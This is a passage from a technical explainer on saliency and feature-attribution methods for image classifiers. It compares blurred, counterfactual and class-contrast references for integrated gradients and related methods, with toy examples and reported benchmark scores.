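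A blurred reference can also hide the role of colour. A classifier may recognise lemons partly by their yellow, but a blurred copy of a lemon is still yellow, so the colour gets little or no attribution. A grey copy of the photograph keeps the detail but removes the colour. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) used a grey copy as the reference for a photograph of a baboon, and IG highlighted the animal's pink face and bottom.

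Blurring barely changes a smooth background such as plain sky, so the background stays dark in the saliency map whether it is blue, white or black.

Objects of other classes can stay highlighted, because they usually have detail that the blur removes. In the example of the dog, the cat and the fence, the values of 1 now represent how visible each of them is. If the blur wipes out both animals but leaves the broad fence posts half visible, the reference is $(0, 0, 0.5)$ and the dog map is $(4, 2, 2)$. The fence loses half its highlight, and the cat keeps all of its own. Adding the shared component $5v$ to both logits changes the map to $(4, 7, 2)$, and the cat is again the brightest region.

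### How much blur?

A wider blur spreads the attribution away from the edge. If we average five pixels instead of three, the reference row becomes 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, and the attributions are 0, −0.2, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0. If we average the whole row, every pixel of the reference is 0.5, and the attributions are −0.5 for each dark pixel and 0.5 for each bright one, as with a mean-colour reference. An extremely wide blur therefore brings back the blind spot for the photograph's average colour.

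If the blur is very narrow, the network may still recognise the object in the blurred copy. If the dog logit is 10 for the photograph and 8 for the copy, the attributions add up to only 2, and the map doesn't show where the first 8 came from.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues arrived at the blurred reference after rejecting the valid image farthest from the photograph, in which every colour value is pushed to the more distant end of the scale. No pixel can match that reference, so it has no blind spot, but it still contains a lot of information about the photograph and can't represent missing information. They found blur a more intuitive way to represent it, but they note that pixels similar to their neighbours may get less importance than pixels that differ from them.

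Sturmfels and colleagues also tested the blurred reference on their 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a blur width of $\sigma = 20$. When they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with blurred ones, it did about as well as references drawn from training images or uniform noise, the two that beat most others in tests of this kind. This may be because the test removes information by blurring, as the reference does. They wondered whether a noise reference would benefit similarly if the test replaced pixels with noise. They described their choice of $\sigma$ as somewhat arbitrary and did not compare other widths numerically, so the test doesn't show which width is best.

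### Blur IG changes the path as well

Straight-line IG with a blurred reference fades the sharp photograph in over the blurred one, so even the first blends contain faint versions of every edge and hair. Blur IG, which Xu and colleagues introduced, instead reduces the blur step by step, so broad shapes appear first and fine texture last.

Let $L_t$ be the image after blurring by an amount $t$. Blur IG adds up gradients as $t$ falls from a maximum to zero:

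$$\text{BlurIG}_i(x) = \int_{t_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial P_c(L_t)}{\partial L_{t,i}} \, \frac{\partial L_{t,i}}{\partial t} \, dt$$

The first factor is the gradient of the class probability at the blurred image, and the second is the rate at which pixel $i$ changes as the blur changes. In practice, the method computes a few hundred images with decreasing blur, multiplies the gradient at each one by the pixel change at that step, and adds the products. Completeness still holds, with the most blurred image as the reference.

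The path makes no difference for a linear classifier, because its gradient is the same for every input. Blur IG therefore gives the same −1/3 and 1/3 at the step if it starts from the same blurred row. The path matters only when the effect of one part of the image depends on another part.

Suppose an image has a coarse shape $a$ and a fine texture $b$, which both rise from 0 in the reference to 1 in the photograph. The table compares a straight line, on which they rise together, with an idealised blur path, on which $a$ reaches 1 before $b$ starts to rise:

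| Classifier | Straight line | Coarse shape first |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough: $\min(a + b, 1)$ | Shape 0.5, texture 0.5 | Shape 1, texture 0 |
| Both are necessary: $a \cdot b$ | Shape 0.5, texture 0.5 | Shape 0, texture 1 |

In the first row, the shape raises the score to its maximum before the texture appears. In the second, the shape has no effect until the texture is also present. All four results add up to 1, so we can't use completeness to decide which split is right.

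Blur IG does not stop favouring edges. Xu and colleagues show that the second factor in the integral is proportional to the Laplacian of the blurred image:

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial t} = \frac{1}{4} \nabla^2 L_t$$

The Laplacian measures how much a pixel differs from the average of its immediate surroundings, so it is zero in an even area and large around an edge. It responds to the outlines of large shapes when the blur is heavy, and to hairs and spikes when the blur is light. Xu and colleagues report that, in their examples, IG is biased towards colour and Blur IG towards shape.

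The main argument for the blur path in "Attribution in Scale and Space" is that blurring only destroys information. Gaussian blurring never makes an existing bright or dark spot more extreme, and it creates no new ones. A random-noise reference does create new ones, and the paper attributes highlights outside the object in an IG map of a starfish to them. In a photograph of a retina, IG with a noise reference also highlighted a bright spot that came from the camera, while Blur IG did not highlight it and marked the signs of disease.

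The path also indicates the scale of the features the network uses. For a "steel arch bridge", most of the attribution arose while $\sigma$ fell from 6 to 3, and for a "Maltese dog" while it fell from 3 to 0. The bridge and the dog were about the same size in their photographs, so the network seems to recognise the bridge by coarse structure and the dog by fine detail, perhaps because it has to distinguish many breeds.

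Blur IG still requires choosing a maximum blur, although Xu and colleagues present it as a way to avoid choosing a reference. They advise making the blur strong enough to leave no information. Blur IG's gains in localization were modest. On 9,684 ImageNet photographs, Xu and colleagues measured how well each map separated pixels inside the object's box from those outside, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Blur IG scored 0.738 and Grad-CAM 0.742. IG scored 0.710 with a black reference and 0.729 when they averaged its maps from black and white references. On 141 retina images, Blur IG and IG with a black reference scored almost the same, at 0.831 and 0.828.

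### A score that nearly doubles

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, published in May 2026, gives the clearest recent numbers for blurred references. It proposes another path from coarse to fine, spectral IG. This method uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the image and the reference into simple patterns that add up to that difference. Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row of numbers. Spectral IG fades in the strongest pattern first and the weakest last, with some overlap. In photographs, the strong patterns usually hold the broad structure and the weak ones the fine texture and noise.

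The comparison used a ResNet18, 500 ImageNet images and three references. Guided IG, shown in the second row, first moves the pixels with the smallest gradients.

| Method | Black (zero) | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The scores are DiffID, which is the network's average confidence in the class during an insertion test minus its average confidence during a deletion test. The insertion test restores pixels in order of their attribution, and the deletion test removes them in the same order. In the main experiment on the same network, for example, IG with a black reference averaged 0.256 for insertion and 0.097 for deletion, so its DiffID was 0.159.

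A blurred reference nearly doubled the score for plain IG but was the worst of the three references for spectral IG. The blur therefore helps most when the path is a straight line, and the choice of reference seems to matter less when the path brings in coarse structure first.

The table also suggests that much of Blur IG's advantage over ordinary IG comes from its reference rather than its path. Blur IG scored 0.312 in the main experiment, and straight-line IG with a blurred reference scored 0.304. These scores come from separate runs, so the small gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

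Averaged over three datasets and three networks, the spectral path, which uses singular value decomposition, scored 0.405. Two other coarse-to-fine paths scored lower, 0.335 for one based on wavelets and 0.273 for one based on cosine waves, so the coarse-to-fine order can't explain the whole improvement.

### Did the highlights move to the right object?

DiffID uses only the order of the pixels and their effect on the confidence in one class, so it doesn't measure where the highlights are. A map's score could improve if the edges of both the dog and the cat ranked above scattered noise in the sky, even if no attribution moved from the cat to the dog.

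Localization tests in the same experiments show how far the two can diverge. The last column gives the overlap, which is the area shared by the highlights and the object's box divided by the total area they cover together. IG used a black reference in these tests.

| Method on ResNet18 | DiffID | Brightest pixel on the object | Overlap with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 55.8% | 0.494 |
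| Blur IG | 0.312 | 65.8% | 0.499 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 67.6% | 0.508 |

Blur IG's DiffID was almost twice IG's, and the brightest pixel in its maps lay on the object more often, but the overlap with the box around the object hardly changed. The comparison doesn't include localization results for straight-line IG with a blurred reference. These tests also don't show whether a map picks the right object out of several. Testing that would require photographs with objects of different classes, or image grids.

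The maps in these tests were computed for the softmax probability rather than the logit, so a component shared by all the logits had already cancelled. When spectral IG was applied to the logit instead, its DiffID fell in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by 0.129 on average. The high scores are therefore not evidence that a blurred reference or a spectral path removes a shared component from maps of the logit.

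The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the test on more than 15 methods with a ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They proved that this can happen even for a linear classifier, where gradient times input and IG give the best possible deletion score if zeros replace the pixels, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do if the test adds uniform noise to the pixels instead. This supports the suspicion that a blurred reference has an advantage in a test that blurs the deleted pixels.

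Insertion gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of its score came from images very unlike the training data. They suggest that maps score well on insertion for quickly turning a strange image into a normal one. DiffID subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score to cancel such distortions, but the distortions differ between the two tests, so subtraction may not remove them completely.

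A later comparison found no general advantage for blurring. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports results for twelve references on two networks and concludes that their effects are "backbone-specific rather than systematic", that is, dependent on the network. On EVA-02, a vision transformer, the blurred reference beat the zero reference on one measure (0.911 against 0.891). It did worse on two others, including deletion, where lower is better and it scored 0.564 against 0.537.

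### Is a blurred scan a plausible scan?

A network's gradients are hard to interpret on images unlike any it was trained on. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a diagram in which the path from a zero reference starts far from the training data, while the path from a blurred reference stays within it. But *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* had already argued in 2018 that blurred patches also lie far from the training data. Which view is right probably depends on the images and the amount of blur. Many photographs have out-of-focus backgrounds, but a medical scan with no detail would be unusual.

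Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) make the objection for medicine in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, and add that a blank reference can look like the disease. In oesophageal manometry, which records pressure in the gullet during swallowing, some disorders show up as missing pressure. The diseased region then has low values in the image, so a zero reference matches it and IG gives it almost no attribution.

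They therefore want a reference that has little evidence for the disease, looks like a real scan and stays close to the patient's own. This is a counterfactual: the same scan as it might have looked without the disease. They generated such scans with two kinds of model:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the scan into a short list of numbers. The method adjusts these numbers until the classifier is confident that the decoded scan is healthy.
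- A diffusion model adds noise to the scan and then removes it again, steering the result towards the healthy class.

With a perfect counterfactual, only the diseased pixels differ from the reference, so IG gives every other pixel zero. Geiger and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error for imperfect counterfactuals, and this limit shrinks as the reference approaches the perfect one. To test this, they implanted tumour-shaped objects in healthy brain scans, so that the original scans were perfect counterfactuals. The maps became steadily worse as the reference moved from the original scan towards a blank image.

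The test on real disease compared the maps with masks of the diseased region. The table gives the percentage of attribution that fell outside the mask, so lower is better. The blurred reference used $\sigma = 20$, and the expected gradients method averaged over 50 training images.

| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
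| Expected gradients | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| One random healthy scan | 83% | 94% | 75% |
| Counterfactual, VAE | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Counterfactual, diffusion | 75% | 85% | 60% |

A blurred reference did better than a blank image on chest X-rays but worse on the other two datasets. The difference was largest for brain tumours, which mostly appear as bright regions and so suit a black reference. A random healthy scan did worse than the counterfactuals on every dataset, probably because another patient's anatomy differs from the input image almost everywhere. The opposite-class references that Vu and colleagues sampled for pathology slides have the same weakness, although they are much easier to obtain than counterfactuals.

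The masks show where doctors see the disease, which may not be where the classifier looks. Suppose a classifier relies partly on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. If the counterfactual keeps the label, IG gives it no attribution, and the map looks better only because the shortcut is missing from it. Geiger and colleagues found a hint of this problem in their deletion tests. Deleting the pixels highlighted by a map restricted to the diseased region did not consistently make the classifier's confidence fall fastest. They could not tell whether the classifier was using other regions or the damaged images were distorting its predictions.

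Counterfactuals also require a second model for each kind of scan. On one graphics processor, the VAEs took between 28 and 65 minutes to train and the diffusion models between 11 and 41 hours. Generating one reference then took a mean of at most about 2.4 seconds, but averaging over 50 diffusion counterfactuals took up to 32 seconds per scan.

The generated scans can be poor, too. Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's features to measure how far the generated scans were from real healthy ones. For brain MRI, the distance was 1,240 for diseased scans and 291 for the VAE's counterfactuals. For chest X-rays, it fell only from 414 to 388 with the VAE and 348 with the diffusion model, although two sets of real healthy X-rays were 21 apart.

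## Does comparing classes remove what a reference image leaves?

Comparing classes removes any highlight whose evidence counts equally for both classes, including highlights that a reference image leaves in place. In the example of the dog, the cat and the fence, the fence adds 4 to both logits. Subtracting the cat map from the dog map removes it:

$$\nabla S_{\text{dog}} - \nabla S_{\text{cat}} = (4, 2, 4) - (2, 3, 4) = (2, -1, 0)$$

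Subtracting the "cat" map from the "dog" map gives twice the part specific to "dog" that remained when we subtracted the average of the two maps. This difference explains why the classifier scores "dog" higher than "cat".

A component $g$ that is shared by all the logits cancels too:

$$\nabla (S_c + g) - \nabla (S_d + g) = \nabla S_c - \nabla S_d$$

The cancellation is exact for any $g$, so we don't need to know $g$. When we add $5v$ to both scores, the maps become $(4, 7, 4)$ and $(2, 8, 4)$, but their difference is still $(2, -1, 0)$. With a black or fence-only reference, the cat was still the brightest region in the dog map.

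### Comparing with every class at once

A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 rivals to choose from. The gradient of the log-probability combines them all. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log P_c = S_c - \log \sum_k \exp(S_k)$$

The derivative of the last term is the average of all the class gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Because the probabilities sum to one, we can write the result as a weighted sum of differences:

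$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k = \sum_k P_k \left( \nabla S_c - \nabla S_k \right)$$

Likely rivals therefore get more weight than unlikely ones. In the example, "cat" has a probability of 0.269, so the map for "dog" is $0.269 \times (2, -1, 0)$, or about $(0.54, -0.27, 0)$. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives the same kind of sum for class activation maps.

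This gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, because the other classes' probabilities add up to only $1 - P_c$. If the dog's lead over the cat grew from 1 to 10, the factor 0.269 would fall to 0.000045. Rescaling the map for display makes up for a small factor, but not for rounding errors. In Cai's example, the probability of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, exceeds $1 - 10^{-15}$. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about seven digits, so a computer using them rounds this probability to exactly 1.

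Cai keeps the gradient large by adding the logit back to the quantity being explained, but this also brings back everything the classes share. In the example, the map becomes about $(4.54, 1.73, 4)$, and the fence is almost as bright as the dog again.

### Subtracting relevance instead of gradients

Gu and colleagues applied the idea to LRP, which had highlighted both animals in their pictures of zebras and elephants. Their contrastive version has four steps:

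1. Pass the "zebra" score back to the pixels with LRP.
2. Construct an opposite concept, "non-zebra", and give it the same score.
3. Pass that score back to the pixels too.
4. Subtract the second map from the first and set negative values to zero.

One variant, CLRP1, constructs "non-zebra" by dividing the score equally among all the other classes. The other, CLRP2, reverses the signs of the zebra's weights in the last layer. It uses no other class's weights, so it doesn't compare classes.

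Giving both concepts the same score makes the two maps comparable, because LRP preserves the total, but it also makes the cancellation inexact. In the dog example, the cat map has to sum to 10 instead of 9, so it becomes $(2.2, 3.3, 4.4)$. Subtracting it from the dog map gives $(1.8, -1.3, -0.4)$, which step 4 reduces to $(1.8, 0, 0)$. This removes the fence, but also the information that the cat counts against "dog".

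On VGG16, both variants highlighted only the zebras for "zebra" and only the elephants for "African elephant", even in pictures of herds. Gu and colleagues also ran two tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One was a stricter pointing game, in which they kept only the brightest pixels, up to a given share of the map's total, and counted a hit if these lay inside the object's box. Both variants scored well above ordinary LRP at every share, but on VGG16 guided backpropagation scored higher than both for part of the range.

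For the ablation test, they covered a patch of 9 by 9 pixels around each map's brightest point and measured how far the activation of the correct class fell:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The contrast improved LRP by more than a quarter on AlexNet but by only about 4% to 5% on VGG16. This test can't show whether a patch separates two classes, because it measures only one class's activation. Covering a patch of fur that supports both "dog" and "cat" would score just as well as covering one that supports only "dog". That may be why guided backpropagation came first on VGG16, although its maps barely depend on the class.

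Gu and colleagues acknowledge that maps for similar classes remain similar. In CLRP1, this is because the closest rival class gets only 1/999 of the opposing score.

### Competition for pixels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute gradient times input for every class and compare the scores at each pixel instead of subtracting the maps. They keep a pixel in the chosen class's map if its score there is positive and the highest of all the classes, or negative and the lowest. They set every other pixel to zero. On ImageNet this requires the gradients of 1,000 logits, whereas the gradient of the log-probability takes a single backward pass.

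In the dog example, the dog map keeps its 4 in the dog region because the cat map has only 2 there. Its value in the cat region drops from 2 to 0 because the cat map has 3 there. The two maps tie at 4 on the fence, and the published algorithm keeps tied values, so the fence stays at 4 in both maps.

Competition doesn't cancel a shared component either, because winning pixels keep their original scores. Adding $5u$ to both logits, where $u$ is the dog region, raises the dog's highlight from 4 to 9 without changing the probabilities. Subtracting $5u$ also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it makes the region's scores −1 for "dog" and −3 for "cat". The "dog" score is then negative but not the lowest, so the highlight on the dog disappears.

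The method was designed to pass the randomisation tests, in which gradient times input still shows the outline of the image after layers are randomised. Gupta and Arora randomised the layers of VGG-19 one at a time, then cumulatively from the top. The ordinary maps still showed a bird, but the competitive maps went almost blank as soon as any layer was random. Applying competition to LRP on VGG-16 removed much but not all of the bird. Gupta and Arora also trained AlexNet on MNIST digits with shuffled labels, and a "3" remained visible in the ordinary map but not in the competitive one.

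These results are example images without numerical evaluation, and the blank maps follow largely from the rule itself. If 1,000 classes have random scores at a pixel, a given class has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the highest score and the same chance of having the lowest. The rule therefore sets almost every pixel to zero, whatever the image shows.

Gupta and Arora also tried the gradients of the softmax outputs and report that these "did not yield good methods". They don't say why, but a possible reason is that these gradients vanish when the model is highly confident.

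### Which rival should the map use?

The result of a comparison depends on the rival. Suppose the classifier also has a teapot class with the score $-8e$, so that the fence counts strongly against "teapot". The dog map then has several possible contrasts:

| Dog map minus | Dog region | Cat region | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat map | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Teapot map | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Average of the two | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
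| Average weighted by probability | 2 | −1 | 0 |

All four contrasts cancel a shared component, and each is correct for the comparison it makes. The cat is evidence against "dog" when the alternative is "cat", but evidence for "dog" when the alternative is "teapot". The fence is either dark or the brightest region, depending on the contrast. Readers therefore can't interpret a contrast map unless they know the alternative class.

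Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), argue for the weighted average. If $\phi_c$ is the map for class $c$, their contrast is

$$\phi_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k \phi_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{P_k}{1 - P_c}$$

For plain gradients, this equals the gradient of the log-probability divided by $1 - P_c$, so it has the same pattern without the factor that shrinks as $P_c$ approaches 1. Wang and Wang recommend a single backward pass from the probability, which is simpler but brings the shrinking back. A backward pass from $S_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k S_k$, with the weights $\alpha_k$ held fixed, avoids the shrinking.

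The comparison used a dataset of 200 bird species. Subtracting the plain average of the other classes hardly changed the Grad-CAM maps, as we would expect if training keeps the average weight over all classes close to zero. Subtracting only the highest-scoring other class made the maps of the top two species exact opposites and left out the third. In one photograph, the bird's head supported both the first and third species, and only subtracting the weighted average showed that it supported the third more.

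To test the maps, Wang and Wang kept only the regions that a map marked as positive, or only those it marked as negative, and blurred the rest. They then measured the probability of a class relative to the other of the top two. They used photographs in which the second class had a probability above 10%. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?*, repeated the test with their own code. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM on the birds:

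| Study and class | Before | Positive kept, logit map | Positive kept, contrast map | Negative kept, logit map | Negative kept, contrast map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang, first class | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Wang and Wang, second class | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Eriksson and colleagues, first class | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Eriksson and colleagues, second class | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |
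| Eriksson and colleagues, first class, second below 10% | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.442 | 0.351 |

In the original study, the second species did slightly better with only the "negative" regions of its logit map than with only the "positive" ones. That map therefore did not help distinguish the two species, while the contrast map separated the evidence clearly. The last row shows that the contrast map adds little when no rival has a substantial probability. Many unlikely classes then share the weights $\alpha_k$, their maps largely cancel out, and the contrast map looks much like the logit map.

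Eriksson and colleagues also confirmed that small pixel changes along the contrast map raise the probability and the accuracy, while changes along the plain gradient mainly raise the logit. They consider this unsurprising, since the contrast map is the gradient of the probability up to a factor. They found mistakes in the published equation and in the stated size of the changes. They could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps; their own had much larger negative areas.

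On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM mostly produced meaningless maps, with or without class contrast. A method that traces attention back through the layers worked better. In one photograph, it highlighted the noodles for one dish and the rice for another, and contrasting the classes made the maps more detailed. But these are selected examples without scores.

### Removing what confused classes share

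CASE, the method of Williamson and colleagues, chooses the rivals from the network's past mistakes. It works on the last convolutional layer, as Grad-CAM does:

1. Compute the gradient $\gamma_u$ of the chosen class's logit with respect to the layer's activations.
2. Find the three classes that the network most often confuses with the chosen one on a validation set.
3. Average the gradients of these three classes to get $\bar{\gamma}$.
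4. Remove the part of $\gamma_u$ that points in the direction of $\bar{\gamma}$.
5. Multiply the rest by the activations, add up the channels and set negative totals to zero.

Step 4 is an orthogonal projection:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar{\gamma} \rangle}{\lVert \bar{\gamma} \rVert^2} \, \bar{\gamma}$$

A projection subtracts a multiple of the rivals' gradient, and a shared component cancels exactly only if that multiple is 1. If we use the three regions of the dog example as activations, the multiple is $30/29$ and the result is $(1.93, -1.10, -0.14)$. After we add $5v$ to both scores, the multiple is $80/84$ and the result is $(2.10, -0.62, 0.19)$. The fence was dark after step 5 and is now faintly visible, although the probabilities haven't changed. CASE therefore suppresses shared components but doesn't fully remove them.

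For their overlap test, which compares the brightest 5% of pixels in the maps for the two most probable classes, Williamson and colleagues took 1,000 random images per network and dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly. The networks in the table include DenseNet-201, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, and ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. These are the results on ImageNet:

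| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Ablation-CAM | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| LayerCAM | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Grad-CAM++ | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Score-CAM | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| CASE | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The five older methods failed in 10 of 20 combinations. Their success on DenseNet depended on the layer used. The last convolutional layer had fewer than 20 active channels per class on average, and these differed between classes. When Williamson and colleagues used the normalisation layer after it, where about 1,050 channels were active, only Score-CAM and CASE passed.

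CASE has a built-in advantage in this test because it removes the direction of commonly confused classes, and the second most probable class is often one of them. Low overlap alone also doesn't show that a map is informative, because two random maps would share only about 5% of their brightest pixels.

Williamson and colleagues therefore also removed the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how much the model's confidence fell. On ConvNeXt, confidence fell by 0.205 with CASE, significantly more than with LayerCAM (0.169) or Ablation-CAM (0.170), but about as much as with Grad-CAM (0.192). No method differed significantly from CASE on DenseNet or ResNet. On VGG, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) did significantly better than CASE (0.132). CASE makes the maps for two classes differ without clearly finding more influential pixels. Measuring the change in the chosen class's lead over the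 second class would have tested CASE's purpose more directly.

The results were similar with one, three, five or ten rival classes. The projection could remove nearly the whole gradient if the chosen class and its rivals were almost indistinguishable, but Williamson and colleagues found that this didn't happen in any of 4,774 maps.

### Evidence that disappears and highlights that stay

Comparing classes removes evidence that similar classes share, even if the classifier depends on it. To separate a tiger shark from a great white shark, CASE is meant to remove the marine features common to both, but those features may be why the network predicted a shark at all. If only a patch of fur is visible in the dog example, the dog and cat maps are the same and their difference is blank, even though the fur explains why the classifier didn't predict "teapot".

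A contrast map therefore outlines the object poorly. Wang and Wang conclude that maps of the logit localize the object better, while maps of the probability show the contrast between classes. They advise choosing between the two according to the purpose.

Comparing classes also doesn't undo multiplication by the image. In the earlier row of six pixels with a white stripe, multiplying two unrelated random gradients by the image produced a stripe both times. Subtracting one product from the other gives $(0, 0, 0.9, -1.4, 0.3, 0)$, which still has the stripe's sharp borders. Black pixels score 0 for every class, so no comparison can recover them. Feature leakage also remains, because it isn't caused by shared components.

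Some of the highlights that remain are correct. Setpal and Liu found large amounts of background in their contrast maps, then trained networks with a loss that penalises those background values. They tested the networks on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds whose backgrounds change between training and testing. The background's share of the contrast map fell from 45% to 15%, and accuracy on the hardest version rose from 81.5% to 87.5%. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.8% when the backgrounds were replaced, but fell from 82.9% to 81.9% when they were left unchanged. This pattern suggests that networks trained without the penalty used the background, and that the highlights there were not artifacts of the map.

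### Adding a reference input

Class contrast and a reference input can work together because IG is linear in the score:

$$\text{IG}_i(S_c) - \text{IG}_i(S_d) = \text{IG}_i(S_c - S_d)$$

The attributions add up to class $c$'s lead over class $d$ in the photograph, minus its lead in the reference. Any component the two classes share cancels at every point on the path, whatever the reference is. A pixel stays highlighted only if it differs from the reference and affects the two classes differently.

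The table shows the dog map with the shared component $5v$ included:

| Score explained | Reference | Dog region | Cat region | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | Black | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Dog logit | Fence only | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Dog minus teapot | Black | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Dog minus teapot | Fence only | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dog minus cat | Black | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The contrast with "teapot" removes the shared 5 from the cat region but makes the fence the brightest region. The fence-only reference removes the fence but leaves the shared 5. Using both leaves $(4, 2, 0)$.

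A path from a reference also helps with vanishing gradients. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods that use a single gradient, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that follow a path. The two-class example shows why if we multiply all its weights by ten, so that "dog" leads by 10. At the photograph, the gradient of the log-probability is only about $(0.0009, -0.0005, 0)$. IG with a black reference gives $(1.39, -0.69, 0)$, because early on the path the two class probabilities are still close and the gradient is large. However, most of the attribution then comes from very faint images, which may be unlike the training data.

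Lerma and Lucas also compared maps of the probability with maps of its logarithm. They could barely see a difference for Grad-CAM, but saw one for a version of it that follows a path. The two gradients differ only by the factor $P_c$, which is the same for every pixel of one image but changes along a path.

Two experiments described earlier combined a contrast between classes with a reference. Shrikumar and colleagues compared digits in pairs, and another test applied spectral IG to the probability instead of the logit. That test measured changes in probability, so it favours maps of the probability.

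*DiffCAM* (Li, 2025) combines the two ideas by comparing an image with a group of real examples. If the group is a whole rival class, the map shows how the image differs from that class. The group can also contain examples of the image's own class, which isn't possible when comparing logits.

The contrastive IG of Vu and colleagues explains the squared distance between two sets of logits instead of comparing classes. In the original two-class example with a black reference, its map is

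$$10 \times (4, 2, 4) + 9 \times (2, 3, 4) = (58, 47, 76)$$

The fence is the brightest region, although it has no effect on the choice between the two classes.

Contrastive IG still did well on pathology slides. With the CLAM classifier, it scored 0.312 for adenocarcinoma of the lung, against 0.162 for ordinary IG with the same reference and 0.147 for a random map. For papillary kidney cancer, the corresponding scores were 0.204, 0.093 and 0.092. But with a simpler network on the lung slides, contrastive IG scored 0.281 and integrated decision gradients scored 0.302. Integrated decision gradients has no contrast term and concentrates on the part of the path where the decision changes, so a better use of the path can bring a similar gain. Vu and colleagues did not test IG on the difference between two diagnoses' logits, which would have shown how much class contrast adds to their reference.
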